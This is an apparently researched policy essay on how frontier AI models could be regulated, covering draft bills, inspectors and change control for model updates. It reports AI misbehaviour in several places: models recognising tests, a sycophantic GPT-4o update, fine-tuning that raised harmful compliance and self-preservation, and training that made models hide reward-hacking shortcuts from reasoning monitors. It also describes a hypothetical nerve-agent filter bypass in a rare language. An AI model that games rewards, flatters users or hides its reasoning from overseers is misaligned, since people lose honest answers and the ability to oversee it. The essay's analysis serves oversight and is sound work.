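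Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could halt the release or use of a model under this bill only by showing a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government probably could not use the bill to block a model that caused hundreds of deaths by giving hospitals slightly wrong doses.

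Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluator. This is nearly the opposite of the grid, where FERC must give weight to NERC's expertise. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of not blocking the model. So the more hospitals and banks relied on a model, the harder it might be to get an unsafe version withdrawn.

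Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stronger proposal in November. It would let the government block training, internal use and commercial releases that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Officials would have to follow a well-defined administrative process. Amodei's standard is vaguer than the one in the company's draft, but it could cover the hospital example.

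The European Commission already has comparable powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through experts it appoints. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

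| | Who tests | Who could block or withdraw a model | On what showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The federal government | That the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The federal government, by refusing approval | None needed, since the provider must obtain approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger before release, or serious and immediate danger for an emergency order |
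| Warner package | NSA | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from listed causes |
| Amodei's outline | Government agencies or licensed organisations | The federal government | Unacceptable risk to the public |
| EU AI Act | The Commission or its experts | The Commission, through a request backed by fines | A breach of the Act or a serious systemic risk |

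These proposals differ most when tests are inconclusive, for example when they can neither confirm nor rule out that a new model would help someone build a weapon. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval and keep the model off the market, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would probably lose in court and the model would go on sale. Such cases could be common because tests for dangerous abilities are still imperfect.

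Blocking a release is also easier than withdrawing a model that customers already use. A hospital loses nothing it already has if a new version never comes out, and a licensing rule has most of its effect before release. Regulators will still need power over models in use, because some faults only show up after release.

### Inspectors inside the companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Two AI companies have voluntarily begun a similar practice with outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees' and compared them to resident bank examiners (*An update on independent evaluators*). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced that it would host METR, Apollo Research, Transluce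 and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators can see things that outside testers can't, such as how a company uses a model internally before release. But they can't fine anyone or stop a model. A nuclear inspector who finds a serious fault can call on an agency that has the power to close the plant, whereas METR's main recourse is to publish its findings. The companies also decide whether the arrangement continues. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

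In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) calls independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and wants a law requiring every company to have them. Amodei's outline includes the same requirement. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Would the companies end up writing their own rules?

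David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In AI, critics use the term for two different worries. One is that large companies want rules that are too expensive for their smaller rivals to follow, and the other is that large companies want rules too weak to restrain them.

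Lawmakers can ease much of the worry about smaller rivals by exempting them. The original FRONTIER Act applied only to developers that spent heavily on AI research, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. A startup trying to catch up with the leaders would eventually come under the rules, but by then it would already be spending enormous sums on computing power.

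The worry about weak rules is more serious. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety commitments in the past two years. Anthropic's draft bill adds to the worry. The company's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, said governments and industry should set standards for independent evaluators. According to Hashim, under the draft that followed, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. AI companies could also pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors in such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

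Capitol Releases reports that Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, sees competition among verifiers as an advantage because the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. He wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. That could work if a verifier faced heavy penalties for missing a dangerous fault, but catastrophes are rare, and a careless verifier could collect fees for years before one happened. It would be safer for the regulator to choose the verifier and bill the provider.

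Anthropic can reasonably defend making the government go to court before it blocks a model. The government has targeted the company before, as Hashim acknowledges, and an official who can block any model could use that power to punish a political opponent. But a clear procedure with a quick appeal afterwards would also protect providers from abuse, and it would let the government stop a dangerous model without winning a lawsuit first. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to revise its language on overriding state laws. Amodei now says that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", Stanton reports.

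The AI industry will have to be involved to some extent, because it employs most of the experts. Companies can draft useful standards if a public agency can reject them, as the electric grid shows. But the voters on grid standards include customers and many kinds of company with different interests, and five AI labs voting on their own standards would be a much narrower group. Banks, hospitals and other operators that depend on AI models should therefore have votes too.

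Government inspectors would be more independent than private ones, but there may not be enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with so few labs to assess, using a government-run system could be faster than building a private one from scratch. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government do the assessments at first and later pass some of them to approved private firms, while always keeping the power to step in.

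The Commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders matters most before the standards are written. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, but the secretary could use this power to deal with a dangerous model almost immediately.

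## How would changes to a model be tested, approved and recorded?

Providers change their AI services far more often than they release new models. They rewrite system instructions, adjust filters, add tools and move models to new chips, often without announcing it. Industries in which a bad change can kill people use change control, meaning rules on who must assess, test, approve and record a change before it reaches a working system. An AI regulator could borrow from three of these industries. On the American electricity grid, companies must record every change to their most important computers. Nuclear operators must work out which changes need the regulator's permission, and makers of medical devices can get permission in advance for future changes.

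### Recording every change

CIP-010, one of NERC's mandatory standards, covers changes to the computers that run the grid. One of eleven standards that FERC approved in March 2026 will replace the current, fourth version in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The new standards allow for virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several software-defined computers. In *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects CIP-010 to be among the standards whose day-to-day requirements change most.

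Under the current version, a company first records a baseline for each system, which covers its operating system, other software, open network ports and security patches. Someone must authorise and document any change from the baseline. Before the change, staff work out which security controls it could affect, and afterwards they check that those controls still work. They have 30 days to update the baseline. If an outside supplier offers a way to check, they must also confirm that the software really came from that supplier and that nobody tampered with it.

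The largest control centres must also test a change before live use, normally in a test environment that models the baseline, and record how that environment differs from the real one. They can skip the advance test in an emergency. They must check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. No regulator approves these changes, though auditors can inspect the records later.

For an AI service, the baseline would include a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. It would also record the full system instructions, the version and threshold of every filter, the settings that control how randomly the model picks words, and the chips and numerical precision it runs on. Instead of open ports, it would list the model's tools and their permissions, since these are its connections to the outside world. A hospital that added its own instructions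 and tools would need a baseline for those.

The check for unauthorised changes would be useful and easy to run. In May 2025 someone edited the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. A program that compared the live instructions with the approved text every minute could have raised an alarm almost at once. The fingerprint would also help customers tell when a model has changed. Many of them request a model by a general name, which the provider can switch to a new version without their noticing.

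It is harder to find a substitute for the test environment. A provider can run the changed service on saved requests without sending the answers to anyone, have specialists try to make it misbehave, and then release it to a small share of customers. But rare failures take a lot of tests to find. If a model passes every one of a set of independent tests, then with 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

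A model that passes 3,000 tests could still fail as often as once in every 1,000 requests. If hospitals sent it a million questions a month, it could give up to 1,000 bad answers. To lower this limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the provider would need three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell when they were being tested.

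A more basic limitation of CIP-010 as a guide for AI is that it is a security standard. Its tests check that a change hasn't weakened the system's defences, so a company can pass them with software that does its job badly. A provider that applied CIP-010 literally to AI could release a well-documented, tamper-proof model that gave worse advice on drug doses. The standard also allows some exceptions for equipment that can't meet a requirement, and FERC's (2026) order on the new versions discusses the oversight and alternative protections that these exceptions need. AI providers would probably ask for many exceptions, because nobody yet knows how to test many aspects of their models.

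### Deciding which changes need permission

Every American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, possible accidents and the calculations showing that its safety systems could handle them. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator can change the plant or its procedures without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change doesn't alter the technical specifications in the plant's licence and the answer to each of eight questions is no. The table paraphrases the questions from eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* and gives a rough equivalent of each for an AI model.

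| Would the change... | Rough equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| 1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent? | Does it make a known harm, such as help with a cyberattack, more likely? |
| 2. make safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction? | Is a filter or monitor more likely to fail? |
| 3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse? | Would the known harm be worse, for instance because the model has access to more systems? |
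| 4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction more than minimally worse? | Is there less protection left when a filter fails? |
| 5. create the possibility of a different type of accident? | Does the model have an ability that could cause a new kind of harm? |
| 6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result? | Could a safeguard fail in a new way, such as by blocking urgent medical questions? |
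| 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | Does the model cross a limit fixed in advance, such as a maximum score on a test of weapons knowledge? |
| 8. depart from the method of analysis used in the report? | Has the provider changed the tests or the scoring? |

If every answer is no, the operator can make the change, but it must keep a written record of its reasons. It also sends the NRC a brief description of such changes at least every two years. If any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment first.

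The word "minimal" lets operators make small increases in risk without approval. Before 1999 the rule effectively required approval for any increase, and the NRC rewrote it because operators were applying the old criteria inconsistently. Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed sets a numerical limit for the third and fourth questions. An increase in the radiation dose from an accident counts as minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the calculated dose and the legal limit. If the calculated dose is 5 rem and the limit is 25, the operator can add at most 2 rem without approval.

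Operators can get the answers wrong. By early 2011 Southern California Edison had replaced the steam generators in both working reactors at its San Onofre plant, having decided under 50.59 that most of the project did not need NRC approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and inspectors found that many tubes had worn thin by rubbing against each other. The NRC found that the manufacturer's computer model had badly underestimated the speed of the steam. Neither reactor ran again. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had missed a chance to catch weaknesses in Edison's 50.59 analysis, although a full review might have relied on the same faulty model.

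The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would give operators more freedom by letting them answer the first two questions with calculations of how often the reactor core would be damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape early in an accident. Operators could do this only if the NRC had accepted their risk model in an earlier application and the change preserved safety margins and backup layers of protection. Existing NRC guidance treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor per year as very small.

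The other proposed change, to question eight, would let an operator switch to a new method of analysis without approval if the NRC had already approved its programme for checking such methods. The agency argues that the present rule discourages operators from adopting more accurate software. San Onofre is a reason for caution, though a good checking programme should catch that kind of error. Public comments were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal was still not final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

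Approving the checking programme instead of each method could suit AI, because tests for models go out of date quickly. A regulator that had to approve every new test would always be behind. But a provider that changes its model and its tests together can't tell which change improved the score. NRC staff addressed a similar problem in 1997 by concluding that an operator using a new method must apply it to the plant both before and after the change. An AI provider could likewise run the same tests on the old and new versions of its model.

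### Getting permission in advance

Makers of medical devices must normally apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change. This is awkward for AI that a company wants to keep retraining, such as software that reads scans. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

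The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. In the December 2024 edition, the explanation covers managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and releasing updates. Because the FDA has already agreed to the tests and pass marks, the manufacturer can approve each update itself.

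The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on the idea gives an example. Software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer has a plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. An update fits the plan if it reduces false alarms without missing more real ones. But if the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA before advertising this. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the current guidance includes a flowchart for telling when a change needs a new application.

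The statute contains two safeguards that an AI law could copy. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't win approval for an unsafe product by promising to fix it later. The FDA can also require the company to notify people if the device stops working as intended under the plan.

Another provision deals with small changes that add up. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device, and a manufacturer may compare a new device only with the version of the older device that the FDA cleared, before any changes under a plan. If ten updates in a row each raise a model's rate of dangerous errors by 5%, the final rate is 63% higher (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each update looks minor compared with the one before. The nuclear rule is weaker here because operators judge each change against a safety report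 that includes their earlier changes. An AI regulator should make providers compare each update with the last version that had a full review.

Advance approval would work for a limited change, such as moving a filter's threshold within a set range, but not for the next frontier model. The plan has to describe specific changes, and a provider can't reliably predict what a much larger model will be able to do.

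### A possible rule for AI

A regulator could combine the three systems by sorting changes into those the provider only has to record, those it must also report, and those that need approval first. The table below shows one way to do this for services that support any use on a list of dangerous uses, such as prescribing drugs or running a power grid. If a change fits more than one column, the strictest applies.

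| Change | Record only | Notify the regulator and dependent operators | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | None | Retraining that fits an approved plan and passes its tests | A new model, or retraining outside a plan |
| Edited system instructions | Changes of wording that leave refusals, advice and tool use the same in tests | Changes to what the model refuses or advises in a listed use | Removing an instruction that the approved safety assessment relies on |
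| Filter threshold | Movement within an approved range | Tightening beyond the range | Loosening beyond the range |
| New tool | A tool that only looks up information from sources already assessed | A tool that can change a customer's records | A tool that can control physical equipment, or act in a listed use without a person's consent |
| Hardware or numerical change | Replacing a chip with an identical one | A new type of chip, new serving software or lower numerical precision | Any such change that takes the model below an approved safety limit |

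For changes in the first column, a named engineer outside the team that wants the change could sign the record. For those in the second, a senior safety official at the provider should sign and confirm that the tests used the exact combination of weights, instructions, filters and tools that customers will get. For those in the third, the official would sign the application and the regulator would decide. Hospitals and other dependent operators would sign for their own instructions and tools, and should be able to test a provider's change before it reaches them.

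Anthropic's experience in 2025 suggests that hardware doesn't belong entirely in the first column. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how bugs in its serving systems made Claude's answers worse for several weeks, even though the weights hadn't changed. One bug involved numerical precision and sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Providers could catch more of these faults by comparing the probabilities that the old and new systems give to each possible next word, which is more sensitive than comparing their final test scores.

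Under the requirements in the table, a provider that edits its instructions several times a day would have to run tests each time, and notices could become so frequent that hospitals stop reading them. The provider could limit the burden by keeping a separate service for the listed uses and changing it less often, while updating its consumer chatbot as often as it likes.

### There is no safety report for a model

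The nuclear rule works because an operator can compare a change with the plant's safety report. Frontier models have no equivalent report in a form that providers and regulators agree on.

Question five, whether a change could cause a type of accident that isn't in the report, is harder to answer for a general-purpose model than for a new valve. The model has millions of uses, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it could do harm. If the report listed harms in great detail, almost every new version would add to the list and need approval, but if it listed only broad categories like "misuse", almost nothing would count as new.

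It is also harder to tell what a change to a model affects. Engineers can usually trace which systems depend on a pump, but retraining a model can alter billions of weights at once, and a change meant to improve one kind of answer can affect others that seem unrelated. Editing the model's instructions can have surprising effects too.

Nuclear operators managed for decades without precise numbers. When the NRC adopted the current rule in 1999, it didn't let them use probabilistic risk models to answer the questions, and they relied largely on engineering judgement. An AI regulator could also accept expert judgement. But nuclear engineers were judging changes to equipment with known functions, usually with physical theory and years of operating records to guide them. AI experts have much less to go on, and might even disagree about whether a new version was more dangerous.

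The closest existing equivalent is probably the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A provider that signs it must write a "Model Report" explaining why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. If the provider deliberately changes the model in a way that materially undermines this explanation, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change. The duty is sensible, but "materially undermined" is even vaguer than "more than minimal", and the provider is the first to judge whether a change meets that threshold.

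Regulators could do better by taking one use at a time. For a prescribing tool, doctors could agree on a list of dangerous errors, and the provider could measure how often the approved version makes them. The regulator could then define a minimal increase as, say, 10%. Even this would take a lot of testing. Suppose the approved version makes 20 dangerous errors in 100,000 test cases. A new version with the same true error rate could easily make between 12 and 28, so a result of 22 would show very little. To detect a 10% increase reliably, the provider would need several million cases for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions tend to fail on the same ones. Computers can generate and mark that many cases, but doctors would have to check the marking.

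There is no error rate to measure for rare catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It is more practical to set limits on the capabilities a model shows in tests, as in question seven. A new version that exceeds a limit needs approval, even if nobody can say how much more likely a catastrophe has become.

### How fast should changes go out?

Testing takes time, and it is easy to underestimate the risk of a small change. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to computers running its Falcon software, which watches for attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

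CrowdStrike treated the update as data for spotting attacks, so it got lighter checks than a new version of the software. Customers could delay new versions, but these updates went to everyone at once. The update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of information when the software supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted anything in the 21st place, so Falcon had never needed to look there and the tests had passed. An automatic checker should have caught the mismatch, but it also had a bug.

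Like the CrowdStrike update, an edit to a model's system instructions or filters is small and can reach every customer within minutes. A rule that put all such edits in the lightest category because they don't change the weights would repeat CrowdStrike's mistake.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of machines first and waited an hour, roughly 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

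AI providers can release changes in stages too, and rollback (replacing a new version with the previous one) is easier for them because the model runs on their own servers. But a rollback doesn't undo a wrong prescription or restore a file that the model has deleted. Staged release also works best when failures are obvious. People notice a crashed computer immediately, but a model that has become slightly worse at choosing doses might pass through every stage before anyone noticed. For listed uses, each stage should therefore last long enough for people to check a sample of the answers.

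Delaying a change is dangerous when it fixes a serious flaw. Under CIP-007, a related grid standard, companies have 35 days to assess a new security patch and another 35 to install it or make a plan to reduce the risk. That timetable was reasonable when attackers needed weeks to exploit a flaw, but it is much too slow if AI can find the flaw and write the attack in a day.

Rushing changes has its own risks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found, which can itself cause failures. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage,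 but there is no evidence that it caused the others. The government and the companies said they had seen no sign that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

A fixed waiting period for every change would prevent some outages but leave known flaws open for longer. A better rule would shorten the wait when delay is more dangerous, and require a working rollback for every change, however urgent. CIP-010 already lets grid companies skip the advance test in an emergency. An AI rule could do the same for a provider facing an active attack, as long as it released the fix in stages lasting minutes instead of days and ran the full tests right after.

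## Would safety retraining have to wait for approval?

If retraining required approval, a provider that found its model would help someone make a nerve agent might have to keep the model in service, unrepaired, for weeks while officials studied the fix. Without any rule, the provider could retrain the model overnight, and a hospital's prescribing tool might start to answer differently without warning. Alignment updates make this problem especially hard because their purpose is to change how a model behaves.

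Experiments and several accidents suggest that safety retraining rarely changes only the behavior it targets, which makes it harder for regulators to justify exempting it from approval.

### Side effects of retraining

Retraining is harder to contain than a software patch, because a change aimed at one behaviour can spread to others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They tried to strengthen each of 24 traits, including cooperation, risk-taking and willingness to comply with harmful requests, in three open-weight models. They used up to four methods on each model: written instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 sample answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for showing the trait. Another AI model then scored the results on all 24 traits.

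In a typical run, the other traits changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one. The ratio was similar for all four methods, so a provider that only rewrites its system instructions can also change traits it didn't target.

Some of these side effects were dangerous. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised the models' tendency to comply with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on the study's scale. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it was sentient raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. When the team fine-tuned the models on text chosen to teach nothing in particular, one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, still became slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests.

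The side effects were also hard to predict. When Claude Opus 5.5 forecast them from a description of the experiment, its best forecasts had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual results (a perfect forecast would score 1). Running the same fine-tuning on other models predicted the side effects much better, with a correlation of 0.71. A regulator therefore couldn't reliably judge an alignment update from a written description, but a trial on a similar model would be useful evidence.

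Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, on models much weaker than the leading ones. A frontier provider uses far more training data and can include examples that hold other behaviour steady, so its fine-tuning may have smaller side effects. But Betley, Warncke and colleagues found the same kind of problem, reporting in *Nature* in 2026 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could start to misbehave on many unrelated subjects. After any fine-tuning, a provider should repeat all its safety tests, including those for behaviour it didn't mean to change.

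### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Repeating the tests doesn't help if none of them measures the behaviour that changed. OpenAI learned this in April 2025 from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations, and newer data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer users gave a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

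OpenAI's automated tests had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reactions and went ahead. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for the model discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems.

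The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it edited the system instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company was trying to avoid new faults. Some users therefore had the sycophantic version for up to five days.

An approval rule might not have stopped this update. A regulator who saw the same good test scores and happy users would have had little reason to object, unless the application included the testers' doubts. Requiring OpenAI to test for every behaviour its published rules discouraged, and to report any objection from testers, would probably have helped more. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems like sycophancy even when the evidence isn't numerical.

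An approval rule that covered every change of weights could even have made the episode longer, because a rollback replaces the weights and so would have needed approval too. Providers should not need permission to return to a version that has passed a full review, unless the regulator has since found it unsafe.

Approval would also have slowed other updates. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. Reviewing them one after another, at 60 days each, would have taken 300 days.

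### Repairs that hide the fault

An alignment update can also make a model look safer while it becomes less safe. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task, such as tampering with the program that marks it.

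Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that Google didn't use for any released model. During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. But solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

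Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. A regulator who judged the change by how often the model talked about cheating would have approved it as an improvement. Someone had to check the model's work as well as its reasoning to see the problem.

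OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar mistakes while training models that they did release. In some of OpenAI's training runs, the AI graders that scored a model's attempts could see its reasoning. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI's account of the accident, reports no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models afterwards, but doesn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning, and "RL" for reinforcement learning.)

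*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis but explains what the tests could have missed. If a model had mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of the affected attempts and got a lower score each time, it could have learned to stop mentioning the desire without changing OpenAI's overall measure. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's accident exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of Anthropic's models.

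OpenAI found the problem when it built a system to scan its past training runs. A regulator that tested only the finished models would probably have missed it. The record of an alignment update should therefore cover both the result and the training, including what the provider rewarded and what its graders could see.

### What updates do to customers

Even an update that makes a model better overall can break software customers have built on it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of its programming answers that would run exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. The code may have been no worse, but a program that ran GPT-4's answers automatically would have stopped working.

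More recent models have the same problem. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 test questions, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 percentage points. But GPT-5.5 was reliably worse on 8.3% of those questions, meaning that its chance of a correct answer had fallen by at least 20 points and by more than luck could explain. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points, and almost all of the drop disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format. A person might never notice such differences, but they can stop a hospital's software from reading the answer.

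Customers are especially at risk from an update when they rely on behavior they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that large regressions were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt didn't state. After one update in 2024, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to give answers that were easy to skim. If a model has always put the dose first, a hospital may not think to ask for this until an update moves the dose to the third paragraph.

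Safety changes to a model can break software that relies on it. *AI Assurance* (2026) warns that a newer model may apply safety constraints more aggressively than the one it replaces. In a small manual test for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), an older Claude model produced a data file from a prompt with missing information, while several newer ones returned an empty file because of security concerns. The empty file may well have been the safer answer, but a program that needed the data could not have used it.

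It takes time to find and fix these problems. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move to a new model the first time, and later cut that to a couple of weeks. Hospitals would probably need at least that long, since a mistake could hurt someone. For ordinary retraining, a regulator could make the provider offer the new version for testing a few weeks before it replaces the old one.

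### Fixed versions

Many providers let customers choose a fixed version, which keeps the same weights until the provider retires it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using one where possible and rerunning tests after every update. A hospital can stay on the version it has checked, try the new one on old cases, and switch when its doctors are satisfied.

But a version that doesn't change also keeps its flaws. If a provider retrains its model to stop it recommending a dangerous combination of drugs, hospitals still using the old version will keep getting the bad advice. Attackers can also choose the old version if it is still on sale to everyone, and they may learn what to try from the provider's announcement of the repair.

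Some customers will stay on an old version for as long as they can. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied changes to public code on GitHub and estimated that 82% of moves away from retired models came after the official shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned a test suite. Hospitals are probably more careful than the average open-source project, but they have more to check before moving.

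Makers of ordinary software often deal with this by offering a long-term version that gets security fixes but no new features. An AI provider can't reliably do the same by retraining, because a safety fix may change other behaviour, but it can leave the weights unchanged and repair the filters and instructions around them. A right to a fixed version should therefore cover only the weights, so that the provider can still make urgent repairs to everything else.

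If the flaw is in the weights and a filter can't contain it, the provider should have to tell every operator that depends on that version. An operator that wants to keep using the version could then record why the flaw is harmless in its own service. For instance, if a model gives bad advice about drugs, a hospital that uses it only to book appointments has little reason to rush to a new version.

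### An emergency repair

Suppose a researcher tells a provider that its filter misses requests for help making a nerve agent when they are written in a rare language. The model behind the filter answers some of them. Hospitals and poison centres use the same service and have good reasons to ask about toxic chemicals.

The provider confirms the fault within an hour. Its repair translates each request into English before the filter reads it. The provider tests the repair on saved requests, releases it to 1% of users for 20 minutes, and extends it to everyone by 3 p.m. Within a day of the release, it tells the regulator and dependent operators what it changed and which legitimate questions the change might affect, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It finishes its full tests within a week. The regulator reviews the repair within 30 days and can order changes.

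In the United States, a drug maker that learns of a new danger can strengthen the warning on its label at once, while the FDA reviews the change. It can't use the same route to weaken a warning. An AI regulator could likewise let developers make emergency changes before approval, mainly when those changes restrict what a model will do, such as tightening a filter or removing a tool.

Restrictions can still do harm, so the provider also sets up an automatic rollback. Suppose hospitals send the service a million questions a month, spread evenly, and the filter normally blocks 0.5% of them, or about 21 every three hours. If the new filter doubled that rate, it would block about 42 in three hours, which would hardly ever happen by chance. The system could then undo the change the same afternoon, after about 21 questions had been wrongly refused.

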